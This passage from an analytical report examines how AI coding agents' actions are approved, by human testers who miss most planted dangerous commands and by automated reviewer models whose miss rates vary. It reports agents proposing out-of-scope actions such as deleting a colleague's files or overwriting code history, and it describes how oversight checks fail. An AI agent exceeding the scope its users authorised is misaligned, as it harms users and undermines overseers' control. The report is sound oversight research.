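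In a more informative experiment, which Anthropic reported in August, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. But even if developers refused three times as often, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

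Frequent prompts also lead people to switch approval off, so requiring approval for every action can result in no approval checks at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

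### Letting another model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automated reviewers for their programming agents. When an agent proposes a potentially dangerous action, a separate model decides whether to allow it. Claude Code's version, auto mode, reads the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

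This greatly reduces interruptions. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas with manual approval a person would have had to decide all 720.

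The developers' own tests suggest that these reviewers catch most dangerous actions.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of agents overstepping | 9.7% |

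The earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Its 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

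*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much higher error rates in an independent test of three products on routine jobs such as deleting old files. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of allowed actions.

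The tests measured different things. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the actions in the independent test were wrong only because of a rule nobody had stated. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files, and it proposes deleting a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the relevant rule appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. A more capable reviewer can't reliably guess such rules, and stronger models didn't consistently help.

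Stating the rules helped a lot. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying which files or services the agent could change, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked only 2–3% of allowed actions. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence. A clear instruction can therefore reduce the error probability as well as raise the catch rate, and it takes little effort to add.

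Automated review is already replacing manual approval for many users. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Should approval be mandatory for irreversible actions?

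The testers' 13.6% catch rate supports Anthropic's earlier advice against rules that require human approval of every action. Anthropic would rather policymakers focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. However, monitoring may not be enough when an action takes effect immediately and is irreversible.

IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice, since irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of its sample of agent actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would ask for about eight approvals, few enough for a reviewer to think about each one.

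The rate would be much higher for some agents. A sales agent might send 500 emails a day, all irreversible and nearly all harmless. Requiring approval for every email would bring back the fatigue that a narrow rule is supposed to prevent. A mandate limited to actions that are both irreversible and severe would avoid this, though someone would have to define "severe" for each use.

Even a narrow mandate would do little if reviewers remained inattentive. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. Human approval is more valuable when the reviewer has information that the automated check lacks, such as whose files the agent is about to delete. Mandatory approval is therefore easiest to justify for rare, grave and irreversible actions,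 with a reviewer who knows the context and has time to check.

### Can an agent earn autonomy?

Some companies plan to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which is often called earned autonomy. Dayos, for example, intends to reconsider some of its forbidden tickets as safeguards improve. This seems sensible, since a permanent approval step wastes time if the agent almost never makes a mistake. But it is hard to know how much a clean record proves.

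If an agent fails each run independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the agent could still plausibly fail 0.1% of the time.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on severity. If a failure costs $20, the expected loss is at most 2 cents per run. If it costs $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $10,000 per run. Reducing that limit to $10 would take 3 million clean runs. The payments agent handles only 50 large payments a month, so even 3,000 would take five years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

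The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers notice only 20% of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, and the expected loss could be as high as $50,000 per run. Poor oversight can therefore make an agent appear to have earned autonomy when it hasn't. The runs also may not be independent. Correctly filing 3,000 nearly identical invoices provides much less evidence than correctly filing 3,000 varied ones.

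Supervision can also make an agent's record less informative. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, has an agent that answers questions from the public. Employees vet each outside message before the agent receives it, and the company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent improves. But if the vetting works, the agent receives few hostile messages, so its record is little evidence of how it would handle them.

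A good record on minor tasks is even weaker evidence about serious ones, because the tasks may differ in ways that affect the error rate. Yang and colleagues gave Codex two sets of requests involving the same kinds of job. When they named the exact item to change, Codex proposed no out-of-scope actions in 32 requests. When they identified the items only by a range of ticket numbers, without specifying that the items had to be the user's own, Codex proposed out-of-scope actions in 75% of requests.

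Results can also vary between types of permission. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents can distinguish authorised requests from unauthorised ones. Each task has two versions, and an agent succeeds only if it handles both correctly. The best agent succeeded in about 60% of tasks. Another agent had nearly the same overall score, but its success rate differed by 84.5 percentage points between tasks that restricted what it could read and tasks that didn't.

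High stakes can make errors more likely. A fraudster has little reason to trick an agent into misfiling a €20 expense but a strong reason to forge a €200,000 invoice. Dangerous situations are also rare in ordinary work. Trębacz and colleagues found too few of them in OpenAI's internal traffic to test their reviewer properly, so they created artificial ones. A company could likewise send its payments agent forged invoices in a test system that can't move money.

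The company could then raise the agent's spending cap in stages. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 varied payments of up to €500 and a thorough audit finds no errors. The expected loss is then at most about 50 cents per payment. If the company raises the cap to €5,000 and the error rate stays the same, the maximum expected loss rises to about €5 per payment. If larger payments turn out to be harder or attract more fraud, the agent can still lose no more than €5,000 on each one, and the company can lower the cap again.
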